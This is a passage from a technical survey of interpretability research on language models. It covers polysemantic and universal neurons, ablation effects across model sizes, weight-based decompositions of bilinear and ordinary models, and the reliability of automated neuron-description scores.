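The study's clearest example of a polysemantic neuron comes from the smallest model. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases with a different meaning from the separate words, such as "prime factors" and "social security". For all 21 phrases, they found neurons that seemed to detect the phrase almost perfectly in their test, firing on it but not on either word in other combinations.

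On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in the second layer of Pythia 70M, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens for its highest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would probably conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German. The interpretability illusion thus also affects MLP neurons, including those in a small model, and using an enormous text sample does not prevent it if people read only the top examples.

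Superposition explains how the model can still use such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security", and each also fires on a different set of other phrases. Their activations sum to 3 on "social security" and to 1 on any phrase that activates only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations, although no single neuron did. Superposition works especially well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

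The weights suggest that superposition is heaviest in the first quarter of the layers. Neurons there tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which a network needs for its neurons to fire on specific combinations of inputs and ignore partial matches. Eldan and Li examined layers 6 and 7 of an eight-layer model. If the same pattern holds in that model, the clear neurons they found come from the part of the network where such neurons are more common.

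### How the best neurons change with model size

Gurnee and colleagues measured how sparsely each model represents a feature, meaning how few neurons a probe needs to detect it well. On average, representations became sparser as models grew, but the trend varied between groups of features:

| Features | From 70M to 6.9B parameters |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, two-word phrases | About equally sparse at every size |
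| Some simple text features, such as capital letters | Sparser in the smallest models |
| Facts about people, programming languages | Sparser in larger models |

One of two proposed explanations is that models learn features in order of how much each one improves prediction. Parts of speech are so useful that even the smallest model learns them, while a dedicated neuron for an athlete's sport appears only in models with spare capacity. This would explain why factual features became sparser with scale.

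The second cause can instead lower a larger model's score, because a larger model can replace one general neuron with several specific ones. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts. If three such neurons each covered a third of all capitalised words and fired on nothing else, each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. The larger model would score worse on the label "capital letters" even though each of its neurons had a clear meaning.

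For parts of speech, these results fit Nathan Labenz's view of large models better than Eldan's, because the probes did not need more neurons as the models grew.

The method can't show how common clear neurons are, because it reports only the best-matching neuron for each feature. Pythia 6.9B has 43 times as many neurons as Pythia 70M, so its best match could be just as good even if its typical neuron were much less clear. The study also doesn't include a model as small as Eldan and Li's, which has a seventieth as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model.

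### Neurons that reappear when training is repeated

Another way to find clear neurons is to train the same model several times from different random starting weights and see which neurons reappear. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five versions each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron in one version, they searched each of the other versions for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if the average of these correlations was more than 0.5 above a baseline computed from random mixtures of neurons.

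Universal neurons usually had a clear role. To identify those roles, the researchers labelled the text automatically, including parts of speech and dependencies, and calculated how much of a neuron's variation each label explained:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 for tokens with the label and 0 for the rest, β is the share of tokens with the label, and σ² is the variance. The hypothetical verb neuron with an F1 of 0.67 would score 0.38 if its activation were always 0 or 1. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.62, well below the 0.8 for the best-described neurons in GPT-2 XL.

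Many individual neurons responded to plurals, negation or particular verb forms, and they appeared throughout the network. The share of universal neurons differed between models:

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% (about 1,530) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% (about 1,210) |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | 1.26% (about 460) |

GPT-2 Medium has roughly 1,200 universal neurons, somewhat fewer than GPT-2 Small, although it has nearly three times as many neurons in total. This comparison alone doesn't establish that clear neurons become rarer as models grow, because Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 Small, yet its share of universal neurons is as low as GPT-2 Medium's. Something other than size must explain the gap between GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, and the researchers leave open whether larger models have fewer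 universal neurons.

### Removing neurons from small and large models

In the 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that fire almost only on French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. Loss on other kinds of text barely changed. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has 43 times as many neurons, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

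Describing one French neuron explains less of what the larger model does with French, so a researcher would have to describe many more neurons to cover the same behaviour. The French neuron in the larger model may still be just as clear.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for neurons associated with a grammatical feature, the agent (the person or thing that performs an action). Removing these neurons lowered performance on questions about who did what by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small and by 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. Removing random neurons from GPT-2 Small had almost no effect.

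Redundancy is a likely reason. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", in a model with 14,336 neurons per layer. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". With all six removed, it predicts "crucial", which can't follow "an". Removing only one does almost no damage, because the other five still promote words that begin with a vowel.

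Large models still depend on particular neurons for grammar, as researchers can show by removing enough of them together. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares removing the neurons in Meta's Llama 3 most closely tied to a part of speech with removing random ones. Removing the closely tied neurons changed the part-of-speech tag in 59.2% of cases for adjectives, 46.3% for verbs and 22.3% for nouns, compared with less than 5% for random neurons.

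### Grammar without dedicated neurons

A model can encode grammar even if no single neuron encodes any of it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny transformers on children's stories and probed the whole residual stream for parts of speech and dependencies. They also trained a second set of models in which each token's vector learned only from predicting the next token, not from its usefulness later in the text. These models predicted text much worse, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53, but the grammatical probes worked about as well on them.

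Tiny models therefore seem to learn simple grammar mainly because it helps them predict the next word. An adjective neuron that prepares the model for a noun would fit this. Eldan's idea about the protagonist neuron requires the model to also learn features that help only with later predictions, because the neuron would store a name for an attention head to copy later. But since the probes read the whole vector, they can't show whether any single neuron has either role.

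Frequent features are more likely to have a dedicated neuron. In the two-layer TinyStories model with the polysemantic neuron 703, the features that lay mostly along one or a few neurons were all active on more than one token in a thousand. Pronouns, verbs and adjectives are all far more common than that, which may have helped Eldan and Li find clear neurons for them.

A general "subject" neuron may also be hard to find because models partly encode grammatical roles word by word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took nouns that appear both as subjects and as objects, and words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They split the average vector for word *i* in class *c* into four parts:

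M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word contributes in either class, β is what all words in the class share, and γ is specific to that word in that class. In six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, β explained only 1% to 3% of the variation between tokens. The word itself explained 19% to 38%, and most of the rest came from the surrounding text.

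The word-specific part also contained information about grammar. After the researchers removed the shared class direction, a classifier could still tell whether a given noun was used as a subject or an object 84% of the time in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 50% by guessing. A neuron could therefore respond to the subject role for some words and not for others. Eldan and Li's pronoun neuron, which they saw firing only on "I" and "we", might be an example.

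Houghton and colleagues also trained simple networks on an artificial language. The word and class parts overlapped more in narrower networks, as the capacity argument predicts. In the real language models, however, they overlapped more in wider models. The researchers suggest that these models use the extra width to represent more of the language instead of giving the same features more room.

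## Taking apart the weights of small models

Probes, ablations and top-activating examples all depend on the text researchers run through a model. The weights don't change with the text, so a description read directly from them could cover sentences nobody tested. Elhage and colleagues analyzed attention heads this way, but mainly in models without neurons. Later researchers have included neurons, either by replacing them with a kind that is easier to interpret or by splitting an ordinary model's weight matrices into simpler parts.

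### Neurons that multiply

An ordinary neuron is hard to read from its weights because of the function σ. It acts on the sum of all the neuron's inputs, so the effect of each input depends on all the others. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, instead trained a model with bilinear neurons, which have no σ. Each one computes two weighted sums of the vector x that enters the MLP and multiplies them:

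nₖ = (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs, each pair with a fixed weight. The MLP's contribution to the score of a possible next token C is a weighted sum of neurons, so it has the same form:

MLP score for C = xᵀ Q_C x

The matrix Q_C lists how much each pair of coordinates in x raises or lowers the score of C. It combines all the neurons, so a researcher can describe how the layer affects that score without working out what any single neuron does.

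Bilinear neurons perform nearly as well as SwiGLU neurons, a type common in current language models. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, compared the two in six-layer models trained on TinyStories. After the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear neurons and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

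### Reading word pairs from the weights

The model in *Weight-based Decomposition* has one layer, a width of 1,024 and 22 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories. It is similar in shape to the model in which Eldan and Li studied attention heads. It has no layer normalisation, so the paper's formulas are exact.

Leaving attention aside, the vector that enters the MLP at token B is just B's embedding, e_B. The score for C as the next token is then

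T(B, C) = u_C · e_B + e_Bᵀ Q_C e_B

where u_C is the vector for C in the unembedding matrix. The first term skips the MLP, and the second is the MLP's contribution. Calculating T for every pair of tokens gives a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next one.

The highest entries in the row for "girl" include "named", "who" and "nodded", and those in its column include "little", "the" and "young". The embeddings alone produce the clearest pairs. The MLP matters more when the right continuation depends on context, as it does after the fragment "pre", which can begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". Pearce, Dooms and Rigg also found some strange pairs with high values, which may be noise.

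Attention adds information from earlier tokens. If head *h* attends to an earlier token A with weight w, it adds w W_OVʰ e_A to the vector at B. The MLP then multiplies this with e_B, which contributes

2w e_Bᵀ Q_C W_OVʰ e_A

to the score of C. (The factor 2 appears because each pair occurs in both orders.) This term links all three words directly, which heads alone cannot do. An MLP could therefore raise "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … in bay".

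One head has a consistent role in predicting quotation marks. Of its 100 largest weights for that token, 99 combine a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. Several other heads help to close quotations. The first head's weights are better evidence of its role than an attention map, but they cover a single output token, and the head could do something unrelated when predicting other tokens.

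### Directions instead of neurons

The matrix Q_C is still too large to read entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg therefore split it into eigenvectors, which are directions that contribute to the score separately:

xᵀ Q_C x = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each direction vᵢ contributes the square of its dot product with x, multiplied by a strength λᵢ that can be positive or negative. If only a few of the λᵢ are large, a few directions account for most of the MLP's effect on C.

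For the output "swim", the main directions at first responded to grammatical patterns that would suit any verb. The MLP therefore represents something like "a verb comes next" as a direction, which may be spread over many neurons. To find what was specific to "swim", the researchers subtracted the average of nine other verbs, including "run" and "eat". One of the remaining directions raised the output for "swim" when the subject was a water animal. Another lowered it in contexts where water doesn't suggest swimming, such as rain and baths.

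A strong negative direction made the model less likely to predict "swim" when related words had already appeared. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that this direction cancels a crude prediction from the attention heads. Eldan and Li's "banana" head would need a similar correction.

These directions can be polysemantic too. The strongest positive direction for "swim" responded both to "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". Such mixtures are likely because squaring removes the sign, so a direction responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite, and because all the directions for one output must be at right angles, whether or not the model's features are.

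A circuit for negation shows how two directions can work together. Pearce and colleagues found it in a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. When the model is leaning towards a word such as "bad" or "hurt" and the current word is "not", the circuit raises words such as "good" and "safe" instead. It should act only when both conditions hold. If n is the strength of the negation and s the strength of the expected negative word, the product ns has this property, and two squares are enough to compute it:

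ns = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)²

If either n or s is zero, the squares cancel. The trained layer has nearly this structure, with one large positive λ (0.62) and one large negative λ (−0.66). An estimate using only these two directions had a correlation of 0.66 with the circuit's actual output. Pearce and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how many other circuits are as simple.

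In deeper models, the method also needs a sparse autoencoder to supply meaningful outputs to analyse, and a layer can look complicated because researchers trained the autoencoder too briefly. In a 16-layer model, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two-direction estimates from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

Depth is a bigger obstacle than width. In a model made only of bilinear MLPs, each direction in the last layer becomes an output to explain in the layer before, so the number of directions grows as the width raised to the power of the number of layers. One layer of width 1,024 has 1,024 directions for each output token. Eight layers of width 64, the shape of the model whose neurons Eldan and Li examined, would have about 280 trillion, even without attention. Most of these may be negligible, but the model's small parameter count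 does not reduce their number.

### Two story collections, two sets of weights

Finke and colleagues tested whether training text visibly affects a model's weights by comparing two bilinear models, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories, their own more varied story collection. Each model has one layer, a width of 512 and about 8 million parameters.

Each model's table of word pairs, which leaves out attention, has about 10 million entries. A small number are far larger than the rest, and these outliers differ between the models.

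| | Trained on TinyStories | Trained on SimpleStories |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | Start of text → "once" | "anx" → "iety" |
| Whole-word pairs among the top 100 | "ran" → "to", "once" → "upon", "decided" → "to" | "want" → "to" |
| Split words among the top 100 | "prov" → "ided", "creat" → "ions" | "ripp" → "led", "spir" → "al" |

Most outliers in both models rejoin words that the vocabulary splits into fragments. The TinyStories model has more whole-word pairs near the top, some of them from stock phrases such as "once upon a time". Between 6% and 10% of its outliers reflect errors in the training data, because they involve stray characters, such as "œ", that appear there by mistake.

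The comparison is evidence that training text clearly affects the weights of models of the same size. Finke and colleagues present it as support for their claim that SimpleStories makes models more interpretable, but the table omits attention, and they did not measure whether heads or neurons in either model were easier to describe. They also say there is still no good substitute for researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with.

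### Splitting a weight matrix into simple pieces

Most language models don't have bilinear neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed adversarial parameter decomposition for models with ordinary neurons. They applied it to a model with four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. TinyStories-33M has the same depth and width, but their model was trained on part of the Pile, so any clear structure in it can't come from training on simple stories.

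The method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with V_c and multiplies U_c by the result. With V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 2), for example, the input (3, 5) gives 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6), and the input (0, 5) gives (0, 0). The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

There are many ways to split a matrix like this. A standard one, singular value decomposition, uses at most as many pieces as the matrix has dimensions and ignores what the rest of the network does with them. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than dimensions, so that a piece can correspond to a feature in superposition, and they choose the pieces by their effect on the model's predictions. Training repeats four steps:

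1. Run a text through the original model and record its predictions.
2. Use a second network to give each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that the model should not need it there, and 1 means that it must stay.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its *g* and 1. Those with *g* = 1 stay fully on, while those with *g* = 0 can take any strength.
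4. Compare the new predictions with the original ones, and adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the difference.

Two penalties encourage a simple result. The first penalises high importance values, so that few subcomponents count as necessary at each token. The second penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, since these may perform several functions.

Step 3 uses random strengths in some runs. The method is adversarial because other runs use strengths chosen to do as much damage as possible. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of "park" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes everything at once would label both unnecessary. An adversarial run would remove only one, which changes the score by 5 and exposes the mistake.

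This requirement also rules out decompositions that predict perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. For example, a decomposition could have a separate made-up subcomponent for every text, each reproducing the right output and switched on only for that text. It would fail once the adversary switched on subcomponents that belong to other texts.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

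Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and the model needs an average of 205 per token. When they repeated the procedure starting with half to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, so it seems to reflect the model and not just the researchers' settings.

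To see how much these subcomponents explain, the researchers measured the model's loss with various parts switched off and found the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss.

| What stays on, with Δ removed | Loss | Share of original training at which the loss was equal |
|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
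| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model's loss is 2.71. Most improvement comes early in training, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to undoing much of the training. With only the necessary subcomponents running, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The subcomponents judged unnecessary must contribute something together, because the model predicts better when they are left on at random strengths than when they are all removed.

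For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result of 10% from replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. Their own result came from replacing every attention and MLP matrix at once, but in a far smaller model.

The subcomponents fail against a stronger adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the altered model's predictions with the original's using KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. After the adversary had searched for the most damaging strengths for 20 steps, the divergence was 0.83. It reached 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, when the two models' predictions had almost nothing in common. Some combinations of subcomponents labelled unnecessary are therefore essential.

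It is unclear how serious this is. A strong enough adversary could break even a correct decomposition by adding up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of unused subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to demand, but they suggest a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers are likely to make in practice. They think a decomposition could have much better resistance than theirs has.

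Most subcomponents seem to have recognisable roles. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't use a subcomponent from several that did. Once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the model did about as well as it did with features found by sparse methods that decompose activations instead of weights.

### One attention rule in several heads

The decomposition treats all six heads of a layer together, so a subcomponent can belong to one head or extend over several. In layer 2, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use. Apart from scaling, the attention score in head *h* is a sum over all pairs of them:

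sᵢⱼʰ = Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_c · xᵢ) (U_cʰ · Rʲ⁻ⁱ U_c′ʰ) (V_c′ · xⱼ)

The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent *c*, and the last factor measures how strongly the other token activates key subcomponent *c′*. The middle factor depends only on the head and the distance between the tokens, because R is the rotation from rotary position encoding. The 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents form 720 pairs, and each pair has its own strength in every head.

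The second head of layer 2 looks like a classic local head. It puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, above the 50% threshold that Clark and colleagues' local heads met. Several other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens, but less strongly.

A single pair of subcomponents accounts for this behaviour in all of them. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so the score depends on distance and hardly at all on the words themselves. In several heads, the pair's strength is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. A local head with rotary encoding should work this way, but here the same rule operates in several heads at once.

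Removing subcomponents confirmed this. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others in the same matrix made little difference to average attention. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to the recent past in every head that had attended to it substantially.

The heads may share this rule because each can carry only part of the information at a token. A head's values have 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has 768. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads overlap in what they read roughly as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. This weakly suggests that the heads collect different information about the same recent tokens.

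The supposedly local head also attends to the last boundary in the text. It does this through the same query subcomponent, paired with a second key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". The preferred distance varies, with one head attending many tokens back and others only a few. Because this rule depends on both word and distance, it is neither purely local nor purely semantic.

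Eldan saw "hardly a mix" of distance-based and content-based attention in a one-layer TinyStories model. In this model, a single head contains both a distance rule and a mixed rule. This model is deeper and was trained on more varied text, so the finding doesn't contradict his, but it shows how a head that looks local on average can also respond to content. If many heads contain parts of several shared rules, that would also help explain why most heads in GPT-2 Small appear polysemantic.

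### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Another query subcomponent in layer 2 has a clearer link to grammar. It activates on forms of "to be" and other verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "seems" and "remain". But the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem".

Two key subcomponents explain the difference. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". At a linking verb, the query subcomponent produces a high attention score only if one of these key subcomponents is active earlier in the text. In "she is", the query subcomponent is active but neither key subcomponent is, so removing the query subcomponent changes nothing.

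The detector is mostly in the fourth head of layer 2, with a smaller part in the sixth head and almost nothing elsewhere. The decomposition can therefore find a function that is concentrated in one head, so its finding that other functions are spread out isn't simply a result of the method.

The detector doesn't match a grammatical category exactly. Linguists distinguish the empty "it" in "it is unusual" from the "it" in "it is mine", which refers to something, but the detector responds to both. The detector also makes mistakes over long distances, where a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

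This case also shows a risk in Eldan and Li's method for neurons. A researcher who read only the texts that activated the query subcomponent would call it a detector of linking verbs. That label would describe its input correctly, but the model uses it for something narrower. The neuron that fires on subject pronouns could likewise matter in only some of the sentences that activate it.

Bushnaq and colleagues found grammatical functions in a small model, along with functions for punctuation and position. Some fit inside one head, but most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head of their layer. This is weak evidence that they do something in every head, because a small weight may have no effect. The removal experiments provide stronger evidence, but only for a few behaviours.

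### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction. When they switched everything else off, they needed only six.

The six subcomponents form two simple paths. In the first, the MLP in layer 1 processes "princess", and attention in layer 4 carries the information that she is female to the next word. In the second, the MLP in layer 3 responds to "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

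These six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't fully explain the prediction because they don't stop other parts of the model from predicting something else. When an adversary could choose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The researchers had to keep 150 subcomponents for the prediction to withstand an adversary, and even then the probability fell to 0.443.

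For "The prince lost", they needed 160, 95 of which were also in the set for "princess". The smallest set for "prince" again had six. Running "The princess lost" with those six gave "his", which suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

At least one subcomponent in the "princess" set appears to be polysemantic. It responds to female names and sentences about women, but also in other contexts, including scientific ones. Splitting weights into simple pieces doesn't guarantee that each piece has one meaning.

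A good description should also let researchers change the model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon and edited it by hand so that the model would write a surprised face. The edit worked but also affected other predictions. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning did better near the emoticons but worse in the rest of the text. Bushnaq and colleagues had picked a favourable case, because several subcomponents in that layer respond almost exclusively to emoticons.

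### Would a complete account be a pile of heuristics?

Participants in one online discussion disagreed about how much could be learned from fully understanding a TinyStories model. One suspected that a one-layer model learns only word pairs, word triples and slightly more complicated patterns, none of which requires a step of reasoning. In that participant's view, researchers would find a pile of heuristics that might reveal little about a model such as GPT-4. Another replied that GPT-4, and perhaps the human mind, might also be a pile of heuristics, and that understanding any of these models would be a big advance.

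A third participant thought that training finds a compact algorithm only when the task has one, as some arithmetic problems do. Writing stories probably has no such algorithm, so on this view the shortest complete description of a model trained on stories might be very long, even if the model has few parameters.

The evidence from one-layer models mostly fits the first view. The largest entries in their tables are words split across tokens and stock phrases. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, each head has about 69 billion possible patterns of the form "A … B C". Some of these can be summarised, for example in the head that links verbs of speaking to quotation marks, but nobody has shown that most can.

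The results for the four-layer model are more mixed. One pair of subcomponents describes attention to recent tokens in several heads, which is much shorter than describing each head separately. But the detector that connects a verb to an unrelated "it" is clearly a heuristic. One participant in the discussion recommended studying models of three or four layers because they are still small but have room for circuits between the first layer and the last.

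Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts, but that its priorities changed substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

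These decisions concern whether complete accounts are useful for current AI systems, and a complete account of a four-layer model might still be possible. Bushnaq and colleagues have not produced one yet. They have traced only a few behaviours, and their diagrams show which subcomponents influence which others but not the exact calculation that connects them. Nobody could use the diagrams to predict the next word without running the original model.

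## Comparing ordinary models of different sizes

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to apply the same measure to similarly trained models of several sizes. Eldan and Li's comparison with GPT-2 XL didn't do this, but several other studies come much closer. Their results seem to conflict. As models grow, written descriptions fit their neurons less well, yet more of their neurons respond to a single word.

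### Scoring written descriptions of neurons

Bills and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to judge descriptions of neurons without relying on a reader's impression. Their method uses three models. The subject model is the one under study. The explainer, GPT-4, reads excerpts in which one of the subject's neurons fired strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives only that description and some text, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

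r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron fires only on past-tense verbs, but the explainer describes it as firing on all verbs. For the text "Tom pushed and Sue runs", the real activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 10. The score is 0.61, although one of the two nonzero predictions is wrong.

Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored far lower. The average in layer 10, close to the layers that Eldan and Li examined, was 0.147, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Scores fell further in deeper layers, and fell steeply as the subject model grew. OpenAI says the method works poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

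If that is the reason, the trend may have more to do with depth than with size. For example, the neurons in a 12-layer model might all score 0.3, while those in a 48-layer model score 0.3 in the first 12 layers and 0.1 in the rest. The larger model's average would be 0.15, half as high, even though its first 12 layers are just as easy to describe.

A layer can also contain something describable even when a neuron in it scores low. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, or mixtures of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This fits Eldan's view that a large model spreads features over many neurons. But the search adjusted the directions to raise their scores, so it doesn't show that the model uses them.

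### Why a high score can mislead

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports an audit of 300 neuron descriptions, sampled from the about 1,700 in GPT-2 XL that scored at least 0.8 (OpenAI gives the total only as "over 1,000"). The researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and they searched a large text collection for words that activated the neuron.

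On average, the neurons failed to fire on 36% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and half of the words that activated them didn't fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher explanation score didn't predict a more accurate description.

Part of the problem comes from the texts used for scoring. Each score was based on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts, which is unlikely. EleutherAI similarly argues that an overly broad description can still achieve a high correlation.

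The audit also tested whether the neurons had the causal roles that their descriptions implied. For a neuron described as responding to years, researchers could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. The audit found no evidence that the neurons had such roles.

Bills and colleagues had proposed a stricter score that would catch some of these failures:

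ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when the simulator's guesses replace the neuron's real activations, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A description scores 1 if the simulator's guesses leave the predictions unchanged. This score comes close to testing coverage, the most demanding of the three meanings of "easier to interpret", but it takes so much computation that the team mostly used correlation instead.

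These problems cast doubt on individual descriptions more than on the trend with size. The audit covers only GPT-2 XL, so it can't show whether errors become more common in larger models.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A useful measure of interpretability should give a low score to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to distinguish excerpts with the activating tokens marked from excerpts with other tokens marked.

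In Pythia 6.9B, features from the random versions scored almost as well as those from the trained model. Even with random weights, a network starts from the same vector every time it reads the word "weather", so an autoencoder can find a "weather" feature that is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance. In later layers, the trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens than the random versions' features did, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the score didn't reflect this.

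The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Scores rose with model size even when the weights were random. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because the larger models' autoencoders had more features, which can make each feature more specific. They used 64 features for each unit of width, which gives 32,768 for Pythia 70M and 262,144 for Pythia 6.9B. Higher feature scores in a larger model are therefore weak evidence that it is easier to interpret. The number of features can't explain the results of Bills and colleagues, whose scores fell with size, because they described neurons instead of autoencoder features.

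### Better explainers for larger models

GPT-4's descriptions in 2023 were worse than those of human annotators, so some neurons may have scored badly because GPT-4 missed a clear pattern. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce greatly improved the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model about five times the size of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted its activations on new text.

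Trying several descriptions of a neuron can turn up one that scores much higher than the rest. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description was of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". A researcher who had tried only one of the other four would probably have concluded that the neuron had no clear role.

The descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by people on a sample of the neurons. The 0.61 is not comparable with the 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, so it does not show that the trend with size has reversed. Choi and colleagues trained their own simulator and scored each description on 20 excerpts with very high activations and only five random ones. Neurons in Llama can also have strongly negative activations, and the team wrote separate descriptions for the two directions, so a neuron with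 one meaning in each direction could score well on both.

Using an even stronger explainer may not help much. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger explainers wrote better descriptions, but that the benefit levelled off. Descriptions from Claude and from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored about the same.

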